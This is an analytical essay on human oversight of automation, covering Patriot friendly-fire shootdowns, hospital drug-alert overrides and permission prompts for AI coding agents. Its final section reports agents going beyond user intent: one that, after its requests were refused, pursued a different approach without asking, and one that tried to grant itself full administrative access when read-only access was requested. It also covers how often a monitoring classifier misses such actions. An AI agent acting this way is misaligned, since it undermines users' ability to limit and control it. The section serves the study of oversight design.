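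The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They checked the track with Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), which sends a signal to an aircraft and waits for a coded reply, but received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules allowed in self-defence.

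The Ministry of Defence does not name the engagement mode, but it describes a crew who decided to fire and launched the missile, which is much closer to consent than to veto. Its summary lists "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, but this means that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that software fired by itself. The Tornado shootdown is therefore a poor example of a machine acting before anyone could stop it.

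The Tornado shootdown is a better example of a check that added almost no information. The software classified missiles partly by the absence of an IFF reply, so when the crew asked for a reply and got none, they mostly confirmed what it had already taken into account. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The same fault misled both the software and the crew, so their errors were not independent.

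The other sources of information were missing or weak:

- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. A power failure might have silenced that mode too, but the inquiry thought the missing codes made the accident more likely.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider air picture.
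- The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world. The inquiry thought it should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

The crew's training made things worse, because the Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms. Yet the inquiry found that if they had delayed firing, the Tornado would probably have been reclassified as its flight path changed, so waiting would probably have been enough even if they couldn't tell what the object was.

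### The F/A-18 and the Defense Science Board

On 2 April 2003 a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* mentions the death of the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, covered both shootdowns in a classified report and published a summary. One of the two aircraft had been mistaken for a ballistic missile. It must have been the F/A-18, since the Tornado had been mistaken for an anti-radiation missile.

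The public summary does not specify which mode the unit was using when it fired at the F/A-18, what its crew saw or how long they had to decide. It describes Patriot's general operating protocol as "largely automatic", with operators trained to trust the software. This makes a veto arrangement plausible for the F/A-18 but does not establish one. The general description does not fit easily with the British account, in which the crew chose to fire at the Tornado, although a largely automatic system can still leave the launch to a person if the software alone decides what the target is.

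The Defense Science Board nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Including the two friendly aircraft, Patriot units engaged 11 targets.

The board traced the losses to poor IFF, weak links between air defence systems and an operating philosophy that did not suit the war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy ballistic missile. This is the same base-rate problem as in the cardiac arrest calls. If software detected all nine missiles and misclassified one friendly flight in 4,000, it would raise about ten false alarms, and fewer than half of its alerts would be correct. The actual chances of misclassification were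 more numerous because about 60 Patriot units could each observe the same aircraft. The board put the possible observations in the millions.

It recommended more operator involvement and control, and noted that this would require changes to software, displays and training. Another button would not have helped the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado much, because they could already decide whether to fire but had little basis for a different decision.

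John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot for the US Army after the shootdowns, emphasised training. He said crews practised routine drills but needed enough expertise to recognise an unusual situation. They also had to stay alert through long uneventful periods and then decide within moments. Hawley argued that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever control the crew has on paper. The British findings on training support him. But training can't replace a missing radio link, and even an expert would have had trouble explaining why a friendly aircraft did not answer.

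### When a veto can change the outcome

The Tornado case suggests that short decision times are only part of the problem with weapons that fire unless someone stops them, although critics commonly object that a veto means nothing when only seconds remain. The Patriot crew had about a minute, roughly ten times as long as MUFASA's air traffic controllers took to judge a suggestion, and still made a fatal mistake.

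An operator can need most of a minute to discover that something is wrong. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, were hurrying to make an unplanned straight-in approach when they entered an ambiguous code that turned the aircraft nearly 180 degrees away from its intended course. They took almost a minute to realise what had happened, according to Olson, and the aircraft later hit a mountain.

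A veto can change the outcome if the operator can get new evidence before the deadline and is willing to act on it. A Patriot operator with 15 seconds may have a real choice if the display shows a scheduled friendly flight on the same path, while one with 60 seconds may not if it shows only the software's symbol. Operators can also get useful evidence by waiting, as they would have from the Tornado's changing flight path.

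A pilot who rejects the software's plan usually has to supply another, whereas a missile crew can reject a launch just by not firing, as long as the target is not a real missile. Olson cites a study in which more than three-quarters of reported problems with overriding cockpit automation involved reprogramming it, not taking manual control.

The argument for automatic fire rests on that condition. An operator who waits for certainty may lose the chance to intercept a missile before it harms the people below. The Defense Science Board accepted that a largely automatic design would be needed against heavy missile attacks. Suppose 12 missiles require decisions within one minute and an operator needs six seconds for each. Under consent, the operator approves ten launches and two missiles go unanswered. Under veto, the system can respond to all 12, but the operator still has time to examine only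 ten, so any response to the other two goes ahead without human review.

Which default is better depends on how likely those tracks are to be real. Let q be the probability that a track the software calls a missile really is one, M the harm if a real missile gets through, and F the harm of shooting down a friendly aircraft. If interception always works, firing by default does less expected harm when

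q × M > (1 − q) × F.

If the two harms are equal, q must be above 0.5. If a missile would do four times as much harm, q need only exceed 0.2. In the example with nine missiles and about ten false alarms, q is about 0.47. If the enemy had fired 90 missiles during the same number of friendly flights, q would have been about 0.9 with the same software. An automatic setting that is reasonable during a heavy attack can therefore be too risky when few missiles are fired, even if the software's accuracy hasn't changed.

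Using veto for ballistic missiles, which leave little time, and consent for aircraft helps only if something independent of the software's original classification can challenge it. The software decides which category a track belongs to, and it had classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The rule would therefore have put the aircraft under veto, the less cautious treatment.

The Defense Science Board expected future wars to be harder because operators would face missiles and aircraft at once, but it still asked for more operator control. These aims conflict in the last minute before impact, so some of the checking has to happen earlier, when it takes no time from the person deciding whether to fire. The British recommendations called for every aircraft to test its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and for a cockpit warning whenever the equipment failed. The Defense Science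 Board proposed safe return corridors for friendly aircraft.

More human control does not always protect aircraft. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

### West Point cadets and seven-second decisions

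Kahn and colleagues tested how future officers respond to wrong advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, used the wings and tail of pictured aircraft to decide whether each belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds, each cadet completed ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, the cadet made a first choice, then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under, all with some university education, who had done the same task in nine countries in 2022.

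Kahn and colleagues report that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. These appear to be percentages of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. The 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have had it, close to the 516 the researchers counted. If half of the advice was wrong, cadets followed about 8% of the wrong advice and the public about 18%. The researchers' statistical model, which covers only rounds with wrong advice, gives almost the same figures, 8.3% and 18.2%.

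The reported rates for rejecting correct advice, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, are harder to interpret. If about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds had correct advice, the 229 counted as rejections would mean that cadets turned down nearly nine in ten correct suggestions. They probably rejected far fewer, because the study counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer. Someone who had already chosen correctly and kept that choice seems to count as rejecting the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the advice from confidence in a first answer. The nearly equal percentages are weak evidence that cadets and the public reject good advice equally often.

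The difference in following wrong advice is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. Cadets answered 77% of the practice rounds correctly, while the public managed 52%, hardly better than guessing between two options. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The groups still differed in following wrong advice when the model adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The cadets also differed from the public in background, and they took the survey three years later, after AI tools had become much more familiar. Kahn and colleagues suggest, without claiming to have shown it, that military education and exposure to AI may help.

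Cadets responded to information about the adviser's reliability, changing their answers in 8.5% of cases when told it had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. The Swedish ambulance dispatchers, by contrast, followed red and orange suggestions about equally often. Operators may find a plain description of how much testing the software has had easier to use than a colour.

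A survey like this can show whether one group changes its answers more readily than another, or whether a label affects people's choices, but not what share of false alarms a missile crew would act on under fire. The cadets earned a small course bonus for completing the survey and faced no penalty for mistakes. They also committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas the Patriot crew began with a symbol that identified a missile heading towards them. About half of the advice in the survey was wrong, so a cadet who noticed the pattern had good reason to ignore it.

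A simulator could come closer by giving trained Patriot crews realistic screens, orders from superiors and occasional false tracks. If false tracks were as rare as in Iraq, researchers would need a very long time to record enough mistakes to study. More frequent false tracks would give crews useful practice at doubting the software, but crews might also learn to hesitate over a real missile.

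## Medication alerts and forced stops in hospital prescribing

When a doctor selects a drug, the ordering software checks it against the patient's other drugs and interrupts the order with a message if two of them can interact. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, the message explains the interaction and the harm it might cause, and often recommends extra monitoring, a different dose or stopping one of the drugs. The doctor can usually dismiss the message and complete the order, and hospitals log thousands of these dismissals.

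In hospital prescribing, the doctor proposes the action and the software warns against it. Accepting the warning may mean finding another drug or rethinking the treatment, so it is nearly always less work to override it and continue with the original plan.

### How many overrides are mistakes?

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that doctors override 79.8% of drug interaction alerts. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) reviewed 16 articles and put the average at 90%. Hospitals differ too much for either average to reliably predict the rate at any one of them.

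An override is justified if the doctor had a good reason for it, such as the patient having taken both drugs together for years without trouble. Researchers usually ask pharmacists or doctors to judge this afterwards from the patient's record. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of overrides that were mistaken ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found a narrower range for allergy alerts, with reviewers judging between 63.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. For interaction alerts, the range was 0% to 95%. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, so much of the spread probably comes from differences in the alerts and in each research team's own criteria.

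Two studies show the effect of the criteria used to judge overrides. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, judged 68.2% of 496 sampled overrides in primary care appropriate, so nearly a third were mistakes. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, doctors overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts classed as very severe, yet pharmacists who reviewed overrides advised a change in only 3.2% of cases. Some of those doctors may have dismissed the alert and then stopped one of the drugs or ordered an ECG before the pharmacist's review. Such a case appears in the log as an override even though the alert worked.

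The reasons doctors enter for overriding alerts are not much help. One of the most common is "will monitor", which records an intention but not whether anyone did the monitoring.

### Poor alerts or a habit of clicking

A doctor who reads every alert carefully may still have a very high override rate. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025) found that only 105 of 1,799 medication alerts (5.8%) at the university hospital in Erlangen, Germany, were both correct and relevant to the patient. A doctor who judged every alert correctly would have overridden the other 94%. The 5.8% is about a third of the positive predictive value of the Copenhagen cardiac arrest software.

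An override rate doesn't show whether a doctor acted on the right alerts. Suppose a doctor sees 1,000 medication alerts, 58 of which deserve action, and acts on exactly those 58. The override rate is 94.2%. It would be the same for a doctor who read none of the alerts and cancelled 58 orders at random, though on average only three or four of those would be the right ones.

A high override rate can mean that doctors are ignoring what the alerts say or that the alerts are poor. To tell which, a hospital needs someone to judge the relevance of every alert, accepted or overridden, without knowing what the doctor did. If doctors override relevant and irrelevant alerts equally often, they are not using the content. If they override far fewer of the relevant ones, the high rate mostly reflects poor alerts. Both explanations can be true, since doctors who see many poor alerts can stop reading them.

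Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, apply similar reasoning to types of alert. If doctors override every type at about the same high rate, fatigue is a likely cause. They describe a study in which interaction alerts had the highest share of mistaken overrides but not the highest override rate. Doctors in that study may have underestimated the danger behind those alerts, in which case stating it more clearly would help more than showing fewer alerts.

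Drug-allergy alerts come closest to the pattern that Ray and colleagues associate with fatigue. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 such alerts in 2023. The rate was 98.5% when the recorded reaction was life-threatening and 98.9% when it was not. This looks like habit, but allergy records are often wrong or out of date, so clinicians may have had good reason to override even the alerts about life-threatening reactions.

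Doctors responded differently to a narrower alert, which warned that a patient's genes affect how the body breaks down common painkillers such as ibuprofen. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that they accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%). They accepted 40% of alerts for patients whose records already listed a painkiller of this kind, and the totals imply about 96% for everyone else. Doctors were evidently considering the patient's history, although a patient who has tolerated a drug before may still be at risk from it. Acceptance stayed between 60% and 66% in every year from 2020 to 2024, so it does not always fall with repeated exposure.

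Ray and colleagues recommend measuring alert fatigue as a large and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. Only one of the 22 reviews they examined had defined fatigue measurably. Their measure would detect a growing habit of dismissing alerts, but it would miss doctors who had learned to click through them at a previous hospital and so started with a low baseline. Response times would help identify those doctors, because half a second is too short to read a paragraph-long alert.

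### More alerts, fewer accepted

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. Acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and a further 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

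If the first relationship is causal, an extra reminder can reduce the total number that clinicians act on. Suppose a clinician who sees three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. A fourth reminder would cut the acceptance rate to 14%, or 0.56 per visit.

Ignoring reminders may also cause clinicians to receive more of them, and more repeats, because an ignored reminder will often come back at the next visit. Only an experiment that varied the number of reminders could settle the direction of cause and effect.

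Acceptance did not vary with the number of patients a clinician saw. It also did not decline in the months after the health centres introduced six new reminders, which is evidence against simple habituation. Ancker and colleagues cite a contrary example, in which the response rate to clinical trial recruitment alerts fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

The results for drug alerts were similar in size but mostly too uncertain to interpret, because clinicians accepted so few of these alerts that any further decline was hard to detect. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% and physicians 0.2%. Nearly a third of the drug alerts were repeats for the same patient within a year, so repeats are an obvious place to start reducing alerts.

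### A near hard stop for warfarin

One remedy for doctors clicking past warnings is to make the warnings harder to dismiss. Brian Strom and colleagues tested this at two Philadelphia hospitals in a randomised trial published in 2010. They chose warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The two drugs cause bleeding when taken together, and Strom told Penn Medicine, the university health system that ran the hospitals, that this was one of very few drug interactions known to matter.

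The researchers randomly assigned half of 1,981 clinicians to the new alert. When one of these clinicians ordered either drug for a patient already receiving the other, or ordered both at once, the software displayed a message that it could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the clinician could get past the alert by entering prevention of a type of pneumonia as the reason for the antibiotic, or by phoning the pharmacist and bypassing the ordering system. The researchers called the alert a nearly hard stop because it allowed these exceptions. For the control group, the hospitals kept their usual practice of having a pharmacist phone the prescriber.

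The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug that had triggered the alert within ten minutes:

| | Near hard stop | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Separate alerts analysed | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within 10 minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Drug reordered within 10 minutes | 83 | 128 |

This is a very large effect for an alert, but ten minutes is a short time. In the control group, the pharmacist may often have called after that, and an order changed because of the call would still count as a failure. In the other group, a clinician who gave up on the screen and arranged the drug by phone could count as a success. The trial therefore shows more about reordering than about how many patients ended up taking both drugs.

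The trial ended early, in February 2007, after about six months. Four patients in the near-hard-stop group had not promptly received a drug they needed, the antibiotic for two and warfarin for the other two. The People's Pharmacy reports some patients waited up to three days. Penn Medicine says none of the four was harmed, but HealthExec quotes Strom as saying the intervention "later caused harm".

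The ethics board that stopped the trial had at first objected to it because its members thought the new alert was so likely to work that it would be unethical to leave the control group with phone calls from pharmacists. They allowed the trial to go ahead only if someone monitored patients for harm, and this monitoring revealed the delays in the group that received the alert.

At the control group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have ended without a reorder. The barrier therefore stopped roughly 85 additional orders for at least ten minutes, with one known delay for every 21 of them. If a dangerous delay is as bad as a serious bleed, the barrier was worthwhile only if more than about one in 21 of those orders would have led to such a bleed, a rate the trial did not measure.

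A barrier makes every override harder, whether justified or mistaken. In the error formula, it raises both a and b, the shares of right and wrong advice that people follow. The forced delays in laboratory experiments had a similar purpose, but they ended automatically after a few seconds. In Philadelphia, a patient who needed the antibiotic to treat an infection had to wait until the clinician made a phone call.

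Requiring a phone call does not stop most overrides when doctors believe they have good reasons. At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, doctors who wanted to prescribe a contraindicated pair of drugs had to phone a pharmacist for a password that changed daily. In *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) found that doctors still overrode 111 of 170 separate alerts (65.3%) in a year. The patients' records showed no harm from these combinations, but with only 111 cases, the true risk could be as high as about 2.7%.

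The password also caused confusion. Some doctors thought the "cancel" button would dismiss the alert, and found out later that it had cancelled the order. They then had to enter the order again and phone for the password.

### Fewer alerts, severity tiers and better timing

Switching on every available interaction alert does little for patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients and found that alerts changed prescribing modestly but did not significantly reduce harmful interactions. *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms* (Baysari, Li and colleagues) compared two Australian hospitals that introduced electronic records with alerts to three that introduced them without. The alerts made no significant difference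 to clinically relevant interactions or to harm. Only 200 of the 37,229 potential interactions (0.5%) had harmed a patient, so if every one had triggered an alert, nearly all the alerts would have been for interactions that did no harm.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of 69 studies, is more favourable, with 84.1% of the studies finding better prescribing with alerts. It covers many kinds of alert, including dose and laboratory result warnings, which may be more useful than interaction alerts. But the percentage doesn't show how large or reliable the effects were.

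The best evidence for removing low-value alerts comes from nine Dutch intensive care units, which switched in random order to software that warned only of drug combinations that were high-risk in intensive care. Among 9,887 patients, the number of high-risk combinations given fell by 12% after adjustment for differences between patients and units. Four of the units had no interaction alerts before the switch, so part of the improvement may have come from introducing alerts rather than removing low-value ones.

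A higher acceptance rate is weak evidence that removing alerts works, because removing those that doctors seldom accept will raise the rate even if nobody pays more attention to the rest. When an American medical centre stopped showing interaction alerts of intermediate severity, the share of medication orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. Acceptance rose from 5.3% to 7.4%, but the number of orders with an accepted alert fell from about 3,300 to 2,900 over five months. The change saved doctors the time taken by more than 20,000 interruptions, but some of the about 400 lost acceptances may have mattered.

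Even so, hospitals are reluctant to remove alerts. In Australian Pharmacist's *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?*, Baysari said her team had trouble finding hospitals willing to leave them off. She thinks a long list of alerts moves responsibility from the organisation to the clinician, who is blamed for missing the one that mattered.

Tiering keeps more of the alerts but interrupts doctors according to severity. A 2009 study by Paterno and colleagues compared two academic hospitals that used the same interaction database, only one of which had tiers. According to the slide *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, doctors at the tiered hospital accepted 100% of the most serious alerts, which were hard stops they could not override, compared with 34% at the other hospital. For second-tier alerts, which doctors could override, acceptance was 29% at the tiered hospital and 11% at the other.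 The slide's explanation is less fatigue, but the tiered hospital also required doctors to respond to these alerts, which could explain the gap just as well.

The top tier made up only 0.2% of alerts, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*. Hard stops are easier to defend when they are that rare, as long as they block only combinations that no patient needs. Warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole would not qualify, because Penn Medicine reported that some 300 of its patients a year still received both, sometimes for good reason.

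Another approach is to send the warning to someone other than the prescriber. Koplan, Brush and colleagues (2012), in *'Stealth' Alerts to Improve Warfarin Monitoring When Initiating Interacting Medications*, designed an alert that went to an anticoagulation team. This suits interactions that call for closer monitoring, because the team can arrange it without interrupting the order, but it would be a poor choice for drug combinations that a patient should never take. Passive alerts, which appear on the screen without blocking work, also had favourable results in the 2025 review, but none of that evidence came from randomised trials.

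An interruption can still work if it comes at the right moment. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another purpose. By contrast, *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (2026) describes an alert for clinicians treating outpatients with bacterial sinusitis. The share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7%, when the software recorded the alert without showing it, to 30%, when clinicians saw it. Supportive care, which the alert was not meant to affect, hardly changed, so a general improvement in treatment probably doesn't explain the increase.

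Clinicians took a median of seven seconds to acknowledge the sinusitis alert. If the alert improved 23 of every 100 prescriptions, each improvement required about 30 seconds of clinicians' time.

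## Permission prompts for AI coding agents

A coding agent, a program that runs on a language model, chooses an action and a person decides whether to allow it, whereas a medication alert interrupts an order that the doctor chose. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until it has finished. Anthropic's Claude Code is a widely used example. In its manual mode, it stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. This is a consent design, in which the agent waits for the developer to approve or refuse the action.

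### Many prompts, but no external clock

Developers who supervise agents face much the same volume of prompts and interruptions as busy operators. Anthropic reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week in Claude Code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes people who turn off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. At six seconds each, roughly the earlier estimate for a click, 200 prompts take 20 minutes. One of the 18 practitioners Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

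The main difference is that developers usually have no external time limit. If a developer takes five minutes to read a command, the agent's work is delayed by five minutes, whereas a patient in cardiac arrest may die during a delay that long. Deadlines can still put developers under pressure. Another interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and reading nothing.

A command may also be harder for a developer to judge than a suggested turn is for a controller. The prompt shows the text of the command but not what it will do to the developer's files, and a short command that starts a script shows almost nothing of what the script does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of problems and finds that gaps in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information.

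A refusal is also less final than in a control room, because the agent may look for another way to finish the task. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach. He could not tell whether the new approach respected the limits he had meant to set. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate ways to refuse a single action and to rule out a whole approach.

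### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Anthropic does not explain the rise. Users may have become less careful, or newer models may have proposed fewer commands that deserved a refusal.

A high approval rate, like a high override rate in hospitals, doesn't prove inattention, because most of the requests may be harmless. The rate would also hardly change if developers became much better at catching dangerous commands. Suppose a developer reviews 1,000 commands, 10 of them dangerous, and refuses one of the dangerous commands and 29 others for ordinary reasons, such as a poor choice of tool. If the developer refused all 10 dangerous commands and the same 29 others, the approval rate would fall only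 from 97% to 96.1%.

The ways users avoid the prompts are better evidence of inattention. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

Developers also admit to approving actions without reading them closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% even among those who reviewed code carefully, so reading the finished code closely does not imply reading the commands that produced it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of the 107 people who answered the permission questions said they read requests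 carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Both samples were self-selected and the habits self-reported, so the true rates could be worse.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents tended to be less careful about approving actions. Seventy percent of them often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have contributed to it because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and grow more casual.

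### Why users reject more plans than commands

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more. This is plausible because a plan describes the work in ordinary language and arrives at a natural pause, before the agent has done anything that would need undoing.

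But a plan also gives the developer more to object to. If a developer objects to 3% of individual steps and a plan contains 16 of them, the chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. The gap could therefore arise even if developers don't examine each step more closely. Rejecting a plan may also be the normal way to ask for a revision.

People who discuss a plan with an agent may still adopt its judgment. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 analysts study data with a coding agent and recommend a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, the agent favoured one of two defensible options, chosen by coin flip. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when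 justifying their choices.

Both options were reasonable here, so following the agent was not an error. But the result is a reason not to treat plan approval as an independent check, because a developer may reject a plan for doing too much and still accept the agent's view of what the problem is.

### One dangerous command in each session

To measure whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, so that the correct answer was known in advance, and recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did not run anything dangerous.

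Anthropic compared the testers with its classifier, a separate model that decides whether an agent's action should go ahead. The totals and the disagreements that Anthropic reports are enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

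Requiring a tester's approval as well as the classifier's would have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it missed. They therefore tended to miss the same commands as the classifier, much as the Copenhagen dispatchers and software missed the same patients.

Anthropic does not report how many different commands the vendor used. If the vendor used only a few, the classifier's 116 misses could come from one or two of them, and its 89% would be a less reliable estimate of its performance on other commands.

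It also does not report how often testers refused harmless commands. A person who refused 13.6% of everything would get the same score without recognising any danger. The 3% refusal rate among ordinary users suggests that the testers did recognise some danger, although the two groups were different people doing different work.

The setting may have made testers more or less careful than usual. They were not risking their own projects, and anyone who assumed the environment was disposable had little reason to fear a destructive command. But they also knew that somebody was judging their work. Anthropic also sells the product that did better, so a replication by outside researchers, on developers' own projects, would be very useful.

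### How much of this is approval fatigue?

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. This is unusually direct evidence of approval fatigue, because the testers were judging dangerous commands throughout, so a decline in prompt quality can't explain the drop in refusals.

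The comparison is still between different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. A tester who clicks quickly will reach the fiftieth prompt sooner than one who reads everything, so the late group may have contained more careless people from the start. The vendor could have ruled this out by randomly choosing each tester's planted prompt in advance and ensuring that everyone reached it, but Anthropic does not describe how the vendor chose them.

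Fatigue accounts for few of the misses, even if it caused the whole decline. At the early rate of 17%, the testers would have refused about 179 of the 1,053 commands instead of 143, and would still have approved the other 874. Most of the problem was therefore present early in the session. Testers may have brought a habit of approving from their normal work, or they may not have understood the commands, and shorter sessions would help little with either.

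Quick approval can also take more time per dangerous command caught than slower review. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a developer who spends six seconds on each prompt and catches 13.6% of the dangerous commands spends about 12 hours on prompts for each one caught. A developer who spent 30 seconds on each prompt and caught every dangerous command would need a little over eight hours. The second developer is hypothetical, and few people could keep up that level of review.

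### Letting software screen the routine actions

Anthropic's answer is auto mode, in which the classifier replaces most of the prompts. When Anthropic described the system in March, it worked in three steps:

- Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file or searching for text, go ahead without a check. So do actions that match narrow rules the user has set.
- Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the developer can review and undo them later.
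- The classifier examines the rest, including shell commands and changes outside the project. A quick first pass errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged.

The second pass is meant to reduce false alarms. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, it cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But the full system let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The commands in the August study were clearly dangerous and probably easier to recognise, so the 11% in that study does not show that the classifier had improved.

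When the classifier missed a dangerous action, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. A request to clean up some work, for example, does not authorise every deletion that might count as cleaning up. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported.

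A false alarm is much less disruptive in auto mode than at a dispatch desk. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier catches 83% of those while blocking 0.4% of harmless actions, its positive predictive value is about 17%, almost the same as that of the Copenhagen alerts. But each Copenhagen alert was shown to a dispatcher, while a blocked agent usually tries a safer approach on its own and involves the developer only if it needs permission or gets stuck. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

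In one incident at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The classifier caught the mismatch, as intended. A developer clicking through prompts might easily have seen a command about billing access and approved it.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans on 14 August 2026, though people who had already chosen another default could keep it. In late October, Anthropic began extending auto mode to most of its other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. Current versions of Claude Code start terminal and code-editor sessions in auto mode by default on every plan.

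Many experienced users had already moved away from approving each step. In an Anthropic study summarised in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over the same range, interruptions rose from about 5% to 9% of work steps. These users had largely replaced approving actions in advance with interrupting the agent when needed, although a fast agent may finish an action before anyone can stop it.

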